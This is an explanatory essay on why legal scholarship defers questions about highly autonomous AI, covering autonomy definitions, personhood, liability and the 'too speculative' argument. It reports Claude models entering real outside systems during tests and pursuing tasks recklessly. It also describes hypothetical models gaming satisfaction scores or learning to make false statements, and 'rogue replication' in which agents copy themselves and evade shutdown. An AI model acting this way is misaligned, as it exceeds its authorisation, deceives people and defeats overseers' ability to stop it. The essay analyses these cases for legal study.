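# Why legal scholarship tends to defer questions about highly autonomous AI

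## What autonomy, legal personhood and liability mean in law

Most of the law that governs artificial intelligence (AI) predates AI and was made for people, companies and products. When an AI system injures someone or makes a false statement, lawyers turn first to these rules, and legal scholars study how well they fit. They fit highly autonomous AI least well. A highly autonomous system chooses and carries out long chains of action towards a goal without a human approving or reviewing each step. Many legal and policy writers notice the questions such systems raise but set them aside, either because they consider the systems speculative or because they expect a later review to address the questions.

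Writers use "autonomy" for several different properties. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, and liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm.

### Three meanings of autonomy

"Autonomous" often means only that a system acts without a person approving each step. A bakery's stock program is autonomous in this sense if it reorders flour without anyone's approval whenever the count drops below twenty sacks. But its programmers wrote the rule, the same count always produces the same order, and the program has no goal beyond the one they gave it.

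Other writers call a system autonomous when it behaves in ways its maker did not foresee. Language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, sometimes invent court judgments. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, notes in *AI and the Law* (2025) that lawyers have cited these invented judgments in court. A careful lawyer might check every draft a research tool produces before it leaves the office. Such a tool takes no step without approval and has no aims of its own, but nobody at the developer could have predicted which case it would make up.

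The hardest meaning of autonomy to pin down is having ends of one's own, that is, pursuing something that no designer or user set as the goal. For example, a customer-service model rewarded in training for high satisfaction scores might, as a side effect, come to steer customers into longer conversations. Its developer might measure the tendency, learn to predict when it will appear, and have a clerk approve every reply. The model would then have an end that nobody gave it, even though its behavior was predictable and supervised. Whether it would have ends in the sense that a person does is a further question, and a much disputed one.

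Real systems can have some of these properties and lack others. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go, chose its moves without human direction, and one of them looked like a mistake to expert observers until later in the game. But its developers gave it the goal of winning.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats autonomy as independence from human involvement. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. Recital 12 explains that the quoted phrase means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system meets the autonomy requirement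 even if a person must type in every input, as long as no person controls or exactly specifies the output. Only systems that run on full manual control fail the requirement.

The Act covers the other two properties under different names. Learning after deployment is "adaptiveness", which a system may have but need not. Objectives are a separate element, and the Commission accepts that they can be implicit, arise from training data, and differ from the purpose the provider intends for the system. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, but the definition itself looks settled, because *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act after the July 2026 amendments, shows it unchanged. The definition separates AI from other software, but it does not distinguish highly autonomous AI from other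 AI, since an e-mail spam filter and an agent that works alone for a week both satisfy it.

English lawyers have used "autonomous" in the other common way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) publishes non-binding statements on how English private law applies to new technology. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* that, under the UKJT's draft statement on AI harms, a technology is autonomous if nobody determined or programmed its outputs in advance. By that definition, the lawyer's research tool would be autonomous even though a human checks every draft, and the bakery's stock program would not be, even though nobody approves its orders. So a writer who says that "autonomous systems" pose no new problem, or an insoluble one, may mean different machines from the ones the reader has in mind.

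### What it means to be a legal person

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Humans qualify because they are human, and companies are the most familiar non-human example.

Suppose three friends set up a company to run a bakery. The company signs the lease, owns the ovens and owes the flour bill. If the bread makes a customer ill, she sues the company, and if she wins, she can ordinarily collect only from the company, not from the friends personally. The lease continues even if all three sell their shares. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, which commonly includes owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. The bundle varies between kinds of legal person, and a company, for example, can own land but cannot marry. It also comes with conditions. An English company gets limited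 liability only if it registers with the state, names its directors and the people who have significant control over it, and files annual accounts.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, distinguishes instrumental from inherent reasons for granting legal personhood. An instrumental reason is that personhood is useful. Companies have it because it lets an enterprise outlive its founders and lets investors limit their risk, and a legislature that grants personhood for this reason can reduce the rights and duties that come with it when they are no longer useful. An inherent reason is that an entity is owed personhood because of what it is. Legal systems that treated slaves as property, or merged a wife's legal existence into her husband's, denied people something they were owed, and convenience would not justify doing so.

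Courts have been slow to extend inherent legal personhood beyond humans. When campaigners sought the release of captive chimpanzees, New York judges acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused, reasoning that rights go together with duties. Critics replied that infants and people in comas have no duties but are still legal persons. Personhood can also have both a practical and an inherent basis. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with human guardians as a practical way to protect something its supporters value for its own sake.

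AI systems are not legal persons today, although the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons". Chesterman argues that most legal systems could grant AI this status, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. The instrumental objection is that a robot differs from a company, which is a group of humans whose decisions investigators can trace. A robot with no assets could not pay compensation, and its manufacturer could shift the blame to it. The inherent objection is that Chesterman finds no evidence that any AI system experiences anything. A compulsory fund for each robot would largely resolve the problem of payment, but it would not affect the question of moral standing. Proof that a system could suffer would largely answer the inherent objection, but the system would still need assets to pay compensation.

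### One accident under four kinds of liability

A grocery company's delivery robot leaves its usual route and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks her wrist. No employee was steering the robot, and nobody can later work out why it left its route. What the pedestrian has to prove depends on the kind of liability she relies on.

Fault-based liability is a duty to pay that depends on proof of careless or intentional conduct. Its main form in English law is negligence. The pedestrian must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable operator would, and that this failure caused her injury. To prove causation, she must show that her wrist would not have broken but for the failure and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable.

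The Law Commission discusses a similar case, in which a household robot that has passed rigorous tests and meets every applicable standard injures an infant while cleaning. The injury was probably foreseeable in law, even though nobody knows why the robot caused it. A claimant need not show that anyone foresaw the exact mechanism, and a robot that shares a floor with a baby might foreseeably hurt it, however small the chance. Carelessness would be harder to prove. If the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and the family recovers nothing in negligence. The pedestrian faces the same obstacle and must also work out whom to sue. The grocery company, the robot's manufacturer, the developer of the underlying AI model and the firm that prepared its training data may all have contributed, and the Commission considers the duties each of them owes unclear.

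The UKJT is more confident, concluding in its final statement of July 2026 that English law can largely cope without a special liability regime for AI, as the technology-law body SCL reports in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to AI. It expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, and it thinks developers of general-purpose models will mostly escape liability for uses they could not foresee. These conclusions concern careless defendants, so they do not help a pedestrian injured when every defendant was careful.

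Fault can also mean a guilty state of mind, which is harder to prove when an AI system acts unsupervised. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system sends investors messages that no one at the company reads. The system has learned that false statements win more business. The relevant English offence requires that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. The company knew that the system was sending messages, but not that any particular statement was false, and a prosecutor may struggle to show that the company took an unreasonable risk.

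Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. Suppose a legislature imposed it on anyone who operates a pavement robot, and one of these robots swerved into a pedestrian. To hold a company liable, she would have to prove that it operated the robot, that she was injured, and that the robot caused the injury. The company could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested the robot flawlessly or that the swerve astonished its engineers. The robot's unpredictability, which is important in a negligence case, would therefore be mostly irrelevant, but the pedestrian would still need to identify an operator.

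Product liability also applies without carelessness, but only if the product is defective. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. If the robot is covered, the pedestrian can claim against its manufacturer, but she must prove the defect, her damage, and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

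Several presumptions lighten her burden of proof. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of injury, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Driving into a pedestrian on a routine delivery could well count as such a malfunction. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that matters more as robots' behaviour becomes harder to predict. The directive covers the injury to her wrist but would not cover damage to a shop's window, because it excludes property used only for professional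 purposes.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another person committed. Typically, a blameless employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. The pedestrian would have to prove that someone committed a wrong against her while doing the company's work, and that this person was the company's employee or in a similar position. This would be her easiest route if a human courier had carelessly run her over on a bicycle. She can't use it for the robot's own conduct, because vicarious liability requires two legal persons and a robot is not one, as the law firm CMS points out in *UKJT consultation*. The taskforce kept this view in its final statement, according to *AI and liability*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The pedestrian can still look for a careless human inside the company, perhaps a technician who ignored a fault warning. The UKJT's draft accepts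 that a blameless employer can be liable for an employee's negligent use of AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. But the less humans do in running the robot, the fewer employees there are whose carelessness she could prove.

If every route fails, there is a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. The Law Commission calls these "liability gaps" and thinks they are more likely with highly autonomous systems, but it does not regard every one as a flaw in the law. Many accidents that involve no AI leave nobody liable, and the Commission judges a gap by whether it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

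### What AI agents do unsupervised in late 2026

An AI agent is software that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal. It is not an "agent" in the legal sense of a person with authority to act for another, although the person or company it acts for is its principal.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, March 2026) lists agents that write software, research markets, build product prototypes, make household purchases and arrange travel. It also describes a start-up founder who hires a team of agents instead of staff, a case Kolt calls a "non-hypothetical". One agent collects material from websites, another searches patent databases for designs, and a third forecasts revenue for a pitch to investors. After the founder's first instructions, no human oversees them until they report back. By then they may have breached a website's terms of use, copied a protected invention or misled an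 investor.

By December 2026, AI agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. During 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had got into real outside systems, which nobody had intended.

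## What counts as deferring a question, and how common it is

Deferring a legal question means recognising it but leaving it to be answered later or by another body. One such question is who pays for harm caused by an orphan AI, a system that is still running although its principal has disappeared or nobody can identify one. A lawyer who describes this case in a guide to AI liability and adds that Parliament should look at it one day has deferred the question. A lawyer who argues that the last known owner should pay, or that the victim should bear the loss, has answered it.

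Rejecting a proposal on its merits is therefore not deferral. Chesterman gives reasons for refusing legal personhood to today's AI, and a reader can dispute them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that a range of official bodies have also recently "considered and rejected" fictional personhood for AI, the kind that companies have.

A court does not defer a question by deciding a case narrowly. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The airline was before the tribunal and could pay, so the tribunal did not need to consider a chatbot that nobody operates.

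Papers that never mention a question are harder to classify. An article on AI and contracts may assume that a company is responsible for every program. Its author may have considered programs for which no company is responsible and left them out, or may never have thought of them. A reader usually can't tell which, so a writer can be shown to have deferred a question only if they mention it.

### Five forms of deferral

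The plainest way to defer a question is with a scope statement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations deal with one another. Australia's industry department commissioned the study from the research organisation Gradient Institute, and the Australian AI Safety Institute published it in August 2026. In every interaction the study analyses, at least one agent is "assumed to be governed by an organisation". It leaves to future work interactions on the open internet between personal agents that no organisation governs.

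In the same study, Reid and colleagues also refer a question to another body. They observe that current law traces harm to a principal who has obligations and whom an injured person can pursue. An agent might have no such principal, they say, if someone set it up to act on its own behalf, or if it outlived its human principal or became detached from them. They write that whether the law should treat such an agent as a person is "a question for legal scholarship and lawmakers".

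A definition can also leave out the hard case. Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that ties each AI agent to an identified legal person. Under their rules, "ambiguous ownership is not a permissible registry state", so nobody can register an agent that acts on its own behalf. The scheme works smoothly for every registered agent because it excludes the difficult ones.

Other writers predict that the case will not arise soon. Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, quotes a 2016 Stanford study which found that no machines with lasting goals of their own existed, "nor are they likely to be developed in the near future". A forecast like this defers a legal question only if someone treats it as a reason to stop working on the question. Linarelli thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board, was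 "a long way off", but he still wrote an article on whether an AGI could be a party to a contract.

The last form of deferral is an answer "for now". Chesterman writes in a 2026 chapter, "For now, AI systems remain tools and property." This does answer the question for present systems. Creators are responsible for harm and users for misuse, and Chesterman would strengthen the existing rules by requiring traceable code, strict oversight duties and financial security for potential harms.

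The deferral comes with superintelligence, meaning machines that exceed humans in every domain, which Chesterman places in a "speculative future". The chapter sets out four options for that future:

- a law that reserves personhood for humans and their institutions;
- a ban on self-aware or self-replicating machines;
- limited recognition, under which a system could act for a human but never in its own name;
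- an international charter to coordinate whatever standards emerge.

Chesterman does not choose between them, and recommends "guardianship today, openness tomorrow". The chapter says that a system that showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability might reopen the matter, but it does not include autonomy among these conditions. If a system became so independent that no liability rule could reach a person or company behind it, Chesterman thinks legislatures could create a new kind of legal person, though legal fictions of this sort can "ossify into absurdity". That leaves the orphan AI to a future legislature with no deadline, whereas a review clause in a statute at least requires someone to reconsider the question by a set date.

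### What became of the agent without a principal

Reid and colleagues had good reason to leave the question to others. They are AI risk specialists, and few readers would want them to settle the law of persons in a paragraph. They were also writing a technical study, which they say expressly makes no policy recommendations.

Their analysis, however, makes the case seem less remote than its place near the end of the study suggests. They describe "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, creating a population of agents that keeps running without any principal's authorisation. On open networks, no party could enforce a shutdown across all of them. They treat much of this as theory because nobody has yet observed agents reshaping shared infrastructure at scale.

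Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals for more than 1.5 million agents. One person can run many agents, so this doesn't mean that the rest had no principal, but it does suggest that anyone harmed by an agent might struggle to find out whose it was. Reid and colleagues defer the question, but they warn that the longer such gaps stay open, the more the habits of deployment "will harden in their absence".

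Three months later Blycha and colleagues took up the invitation. One section of their paper, which they call "an attempt to undertake that legal scholarship work", matches each failure that Reid and colleagues identified with a legal and technical response. Their register would record who is responsible for an agent, and software would check each of the agent's acts against its legal authority before the act took effect. An agent that lost its principal would lose that authority when its credentials expired, or when it failed to contact the control system within a permitted interval. Every registered business would then refuse to deal with it.

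That is a practical answer for commerce, but it does much less for a stranger whom an unregistered agent harms. Blycha and colleagues concede that their scheme leaves rogue replication "unaffected" outside the registered economy, and that a victim with no contract must seek a remedy in the ordinary common law, "if at all". They write that whether the law should recognise an agent without a principal as a person "remains open in both" the Australian study and their own paper.

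Technical writers have thus passed the question to legal writers, and it is still unanswered, partly because no one in legal scholarship is obliged to answer it. A law reform body ordinarily reports on a question that a minister refers to it, but a technical author who leaves a question to scholars in general depends on one of them being interested enough to take it up.

### What the surveys of law professors measured

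These examples show that deferral happens, but not how often. Haney (2019) makes the broadest accusation, writing in *The Perils and Promises of Artificial General Intelligence* that legal scholarship "has either denied or relatively ignored" the accelerating progress of AI. The footnotes to that passage cite only a 2017 essay on AI policy by the law professor Ryan Calo, from which Haney quotes the advice to focus on "more immediate harms". One essay can prove that a view exists, and perhaps that it was influential, but not what a whole field was doing.

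No one appears to have published a count of how often legal scholars defer questions about highly autonomous AI, or a citation study that could substitute for one. The closest evidence comes from surveys that asked law professors about the legal status of AI.

Martínez and Tobia (2023) surveyed more than 500 professors at leading American law schools about legal theory, education and practice. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports that just over six percent counted at least some artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. Martínez and Christoph Winter also surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities across the English-speaking world. As the two explain in an essay on Verfassungsblog, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much legal protection various groups have and should have, including living humans, future generations, animals, the environment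 and AI. Participants also answered which groups could have standing, the right to bring a case in court, according to a summary from the Environmental Law Institute. Just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving standing to sentient AI, assuming it existed.

The two figures don't establish that professors become more open to the idea when told to assume the technology exists, because the surveys drew on different groups of academics and standing is much narrower than personhood. The question about standing also depended on sentience, which is separate from autonomy. A system could run a business for months without feeling anything, or be sentient and do nothing without permission. Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure deferral, since a professor who responds that AI systems are not persons has answered the question.

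The surveys do suggest another explanation for some apparent deferral. If about nineteen in twenty American law professors don't regard any AI as a legal person, an author may pass over personhood quickly because the answer seems obvious. That author has rejected the idea without arguing against it, which is a different failing from deferring the question.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions on extending legal personality. The survey found little support from judges on the question of when fictional personhood might expand, but it does not show what scholars were writing.

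A proper count would be tedious but feasible. Researchers would sample articles on AI and law from each year, mark those that raise a question about highly autonomous systems, and record whether the author answers it, rejects a proposal or leaves the matter open. The result would depend heavily on the sample. A search for "personhood" would mostly find articles by people who had engaged with the subject, while a sample of everything on AI and law would include many articles on copyright and privacy, where nobody would expect the question to come up. At least two people would need to read each article independently, because "no" and "not yet" are easy to confuse, and Chesterman's chapter contains both.

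### Scholars who did not wait

Some legal scholars took up these questions long before the technology existed. In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum published *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* describes the paper's two central thought experiments. In one, Solum asked what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. In the other, an AI claims rights under the US Constitution. The trustee case is more useful for questions of autonomy because trustees have to exercise judgment and answer for losses they wrongly cause. Anyone who proposes an AI for the job must explain how it would do both.

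In their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that the law could treat programs that make contracts as the legal agents of the people who use them. They also considered personhood for such programs.

From 2014 onwards, Shawn Bayern instead looked to existing company law for a way to put a program in control of a legal person. The argument starts from the point, which Linarelli quotes, that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to "arbitrary features of the state of any process". A company's internal agreement could therefore provide that the company will do whatever a certain program's output specifies. If the human members then left, and the law let the company continue without them, the program would control the company. Lynn LoPucki examined the dangers of such arrangements in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). On this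 view, as *Human Indignity* (2018) relates, anyone can confer personhood on an algorithm "merely by putting it in control of a limited liability company".

If Bayern is right, a program could come to exercise a company's powers while scholars are still deferring the question, without a legislature creating a new legal status or a judge approving one. Linarelli is more cautious, writing only that American law "may permit" a company with no members to operate under an automated system.

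Linarelli's own article shows how much a scholar can say about a technology that does not exist. English and American courts decide whether there is a contract by what the parties said and did, ignoring their private intentions. The American judge Learned Hand said that even if twenty bishops proved that a party meant something unusual by the words used, the usual meaning would normally bind that party. Linarelli compares this with Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also judges by outward performance. An AGI that bargained like a human would pass, whether or not it had anything like an intention. Linarelli accepts that contract law may be unable to decide the prior question of whether an AGI is a legal person. He leaves that question largely open and turns to how designers could make an AGI fit to bargain with humans.

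Chesterman cites other writers who went further, proposing to try robot criminals and punish them by reprogramming or destruction. He also cites comparisons with the Roman *peculium*, under which a slave could do business without being a legal person.

Work from the past two years is more varied, and some of it favours acting sooner. Mejia (2025), in *Persona Ex Machina*, argues that the more independent machines become, the less the law can attribute their actions to owners and users. She calls the perfection of AI for widespread use merely "not entirely impossible", yet she wants protective legal measures in place. Her prediction is nearly as cautious as the Stanford study's, but she draws the opposite conclusion. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* identifies an emerging consensus that the reasons for considering AI personhood at all are reasons for full personhood, which carries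 fundamental rights. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects American politics to eventually recognise some form of AI personhood, and thinks lawyers could base an argument for it on the rights of business corporations.

These dozen or so works over 34 years show that legal scholars haven't ignored the subject, but they could be a tiny share of what the field produced, so they can't show that most scholars have addressed it. Most of these authors ask whether an AI could be a person, a trustee or a party to a contract. Fewer start with the person an orphan AI has injured and ask who will pay.

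### Has law "not even begun to prepare"?

Salib and Goldstein make the sharpest recent version of the complaint in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*. They write that the legal system has "not even begun to prepare" for AGI. Their claim covers highly autonomous AI because they use OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks.

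Salib and Goldstein qualify this in their next sentence, where they say scholars have begun to advocate laws that would hold humans accountable for misusing AI. Their examples include Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, and Chinmayi Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers as a profession. Salib and Goldstein would welcome such laws, but they believe that rules designed to hold humans accountable "will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight". They want law that governs AGI directly, beginning with rights for AI systems to make contracts, hold property and sue.

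Whether the statement is true depends on what counts as preparation. If only rules addressed to AI systems themselves count, it is nearly true of current law, under which no AI system is a legal person or has duties of its own. But a reader who thinks strict liability for developers would still work when no human is watching will say that Weil has been preparing for some time. Salib and Goldstein can't rule that out by definition. They have to show that liability for humans fails, which they can't do just by saying how little anyone has done.

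Taken literally, the claim is too strong even for institutions. The European Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons in 2017, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024 that the governor vetoed, and the Law Commission discussed liability gaps from highly autonomous systems in 2025. None of this produced a rule for AGI, but all of it was a beginning. Salib and Goldstein apply the claim to law and legal institutions, not to scholarship, which had begun to address these questions more than three decades earlier. They make a narrower claim about their own work, that it is the first to investigate systematically how law affects the risk of catastrophic conflict between humans and AI. Solum's discussion of a trustee and Bayern's of a company without members do not contradict that.

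## The argument that questions about advanced AI are too speculative to answer now

Salib and Goldstein think lawyers are late in preparing for AGI. The usual reply is that it is still too early. Writers seldom set that reply out in full, but it has four premises:

1. Highly autonomous AI is a long way off.
2. Attention is scarce, and the harms AI does today need it more.
3. Rules written before anyone knows the facts fit badly.
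4. Legislators, regulators and courts can act in time once the systems arrive.

Anyone who accepts all four has a good reason to defer. The law professor Ryan Calo made an influential case for the first two in the essay that Haney cites as evidence of the field's neglect.

### Calo on the "AI apocalypse"

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) is a newcomer's guide to the subject. Most of the essay lists questions Calo considers pressing, such as biased decisions, the use of force, safety certification, privacy and lost jobs. Near the end, he addresses readers who think he has left out the main question, whether AI might end humanity. He thinks it will not, "at least not in anything like the foreseeable future".

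Calo relies partly on AI researchers who had criticised *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than humans might turn on their creators. The critics saw no path from existing techniques to the full intelligence of even a lower mammal, and no reason why a superintelligent machine would want to dominate anyone unless somebody programmed it to. Calo also considers accidents, such as a system that destroys the Earth because someone told it to make paperclips, but he doubts that one system would be both primitive enough to fixate on an arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. He worries more about malicious people using AI, though he considers the path from their attacks to extinction narrow.

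He writes that if there is any risk to humanity, "some thought and debate is worthwhile", and mentions having heard established computer scientists voice versions of the fear. But he objects to disproportionate attention, which could distract policymakers from present harms and discourage investment in research on them. He calls this opportunity cost the strongest argument against dwelling on killer machines "in 2017", and describes the result as an "AI Policy Winter", a term he borrows from the information scientist Solon Barocas.

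This argument concerns extinction. Someone who loses their savings to an unsupervised program raises a much more ordinary question, and Calo says his essay does not systematically review how AI challenges existing legal doctrines. A lawyer who cites the essay as a reason to leave orphan AI alone applies it too broadly. But lawyers can easily use the same reasoning for any legal question about machines that do not exist yet.

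In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, along with technology executives and others, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Calo responded in the online magazine Undark that he still thought the risk low, and saw "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. He accepted that society could in theory attend to both kinds of problem, but wrote that "money and attention are finite".

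In 2017 Calo reported the view that such warnings came almost entirely from people who had never worked in AI. By 2023 people building AI were giving them too, and Calo asked what they stood to gain. He suggested that talking about a distant catastrophe costs companies less than repairing present harms and makes their products look powerful. He may be right, but the inexperience or financial interest of the people giving a warning doesn't show how likely the danger is.

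### How far off the systems are

In the 2017 essay, Calo attributes to "the mainstream AI community" the forecast that people were hundreds of years away from understanding how to build machines that could form an intent to harm. A year earlier, the Stanford study that Linarelli quotes had expressed nearly as much confidence about machines with lasting goals of their own.

Nine years later, AI agents complete long software tasks on their own, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. These advances do not prove that a machine can intend harm, but liability for highly autonomous AI does not depend on hostile intent, since a delivery robot can break a pedestrian's wrist without it.

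The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show how little intent matters. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. This is a mild version of the combination that Calo considered unlikely, since the models were skilled enough to break into an organisation's computers yet kept to their assigned task despite signs that the organisation was real. Although the models came nowhere near outwitting humanity, lawyers can reasonably ask who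 should pay for the damage.

Forecasts have changed too. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel's forecast changed in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics, which may be a poor guide to its progress in other work because a computer can check a proof.

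Some researchers still expect a long wait for full automation. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) provides evidence for caution. Epoch, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

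Even Erdil's date is close by the standards of legislation. Calo's essay mentions a statute on the privacy of electronic communications that Congress passed in 1986 and was still causing problems 31 years later. A liability statute passed in 2026 could easily still be in force in 2040.

People already use highly autonomous AI, so the claim that such systems are far off is false. Machines that exceed humans in every domain may still be far off. Progress in software and mathematics offers little guidance on whether a machine could suffer, which is a separate question.

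### Whether the two kinds of work compete

Calo's point about finite attention has had plenty of support. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, warn that a focus on extinction may keep people from addressing the dangers AI poses to society today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

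A scholar who spends an hour on orphan AI clearly cannot spend that hour on the software that some American courts use to assess defendants. It is harder to show that attention to one subject reduces attention to the other across a whole society or profession.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point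 scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants continued to rate as more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in their larger third experiment.

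The study is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that frightening headlines make readers worry less about other problems. But Calo was also talking about money and policymakers' time, and a survey of the public can't show how foundations divide their grants or how parliamentary committees spend their time.

A closer parallel is the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. In 2003 a group of researchers complained that ethical work on nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Nordmann and Rip (2009) report in *Mind the gap revisited* that six years later the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers. They thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists were debating devices that could read people's thoughts, while few noticed that deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's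 disease, could also alter a patient's mood or personality.

If Nordmann and Rip are right, a scholarly field can spend its effort on the wrong things. But their evidence is two examples, which do not show that the people writing about thought-reading would otherwise have written about Parkinson's disease, since some might have left the field.

The amount of competition also depends on the question. A paper on whether a conscious machine should vote will probably do little for people AI harms this year, but one on who pays for harm caused by an unsupervised agent could help the start-up founder in Kolt's example, whose agents may already have misled an investor. Calo himself wanted governments to hire technical experts and remove legal obstacles to outside scrutiny of AI systems, and both measures would be as useful for highly autonomous systems as for simpler ones. A rule that made developers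 pay for harm caused by their unsupervised systems would also not suit the companies that Calo suspects of changing the subject, because it would cost them money.

### Rules that come too early and rules that come too late

In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, Calo gives an example of a rule that fitted badly, Nevada's pioneering law on driverless cars. Google had offered the state a chance to lead, and legislators drafted the law around Google's car, in which the computer did everything. The law therefore applied whenever a computer did what a driver would ordinarily do. Makers of luxury cars then realised that it also covered lane correction, adaptive cruise control and self-parking, so they too would have to get special licence plates and put up a large bond. Within a year Nevada had to repeal the law and start again.

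*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that some early efforts to regulate cyberspace overreached. It doubts that AI requires people to completely rethink regulation, because AI mostly transforms activities that existing jurisdictions cover.

But acting early was only part of Nevada's mistake. Calo blames legislators for treating one company's product as the only form the technology could take, an error they could also have made ten years later. In the 2017 essay, he contrasts the 1986 communications statute, which became outdated because it relied on too many assumptions about how electronic messages would work, with the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. That standard is largely technology-neutral, and the agency still applies it to new products. Nevada's mistake was also easy to correct, because few people had yet arranged their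 affairs around the law.

Mistakes of this kind become harder to correct with time, which is half of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change its course, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what should change. In Collingridge's words, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later they know the effects, but the technology has become entrenched.

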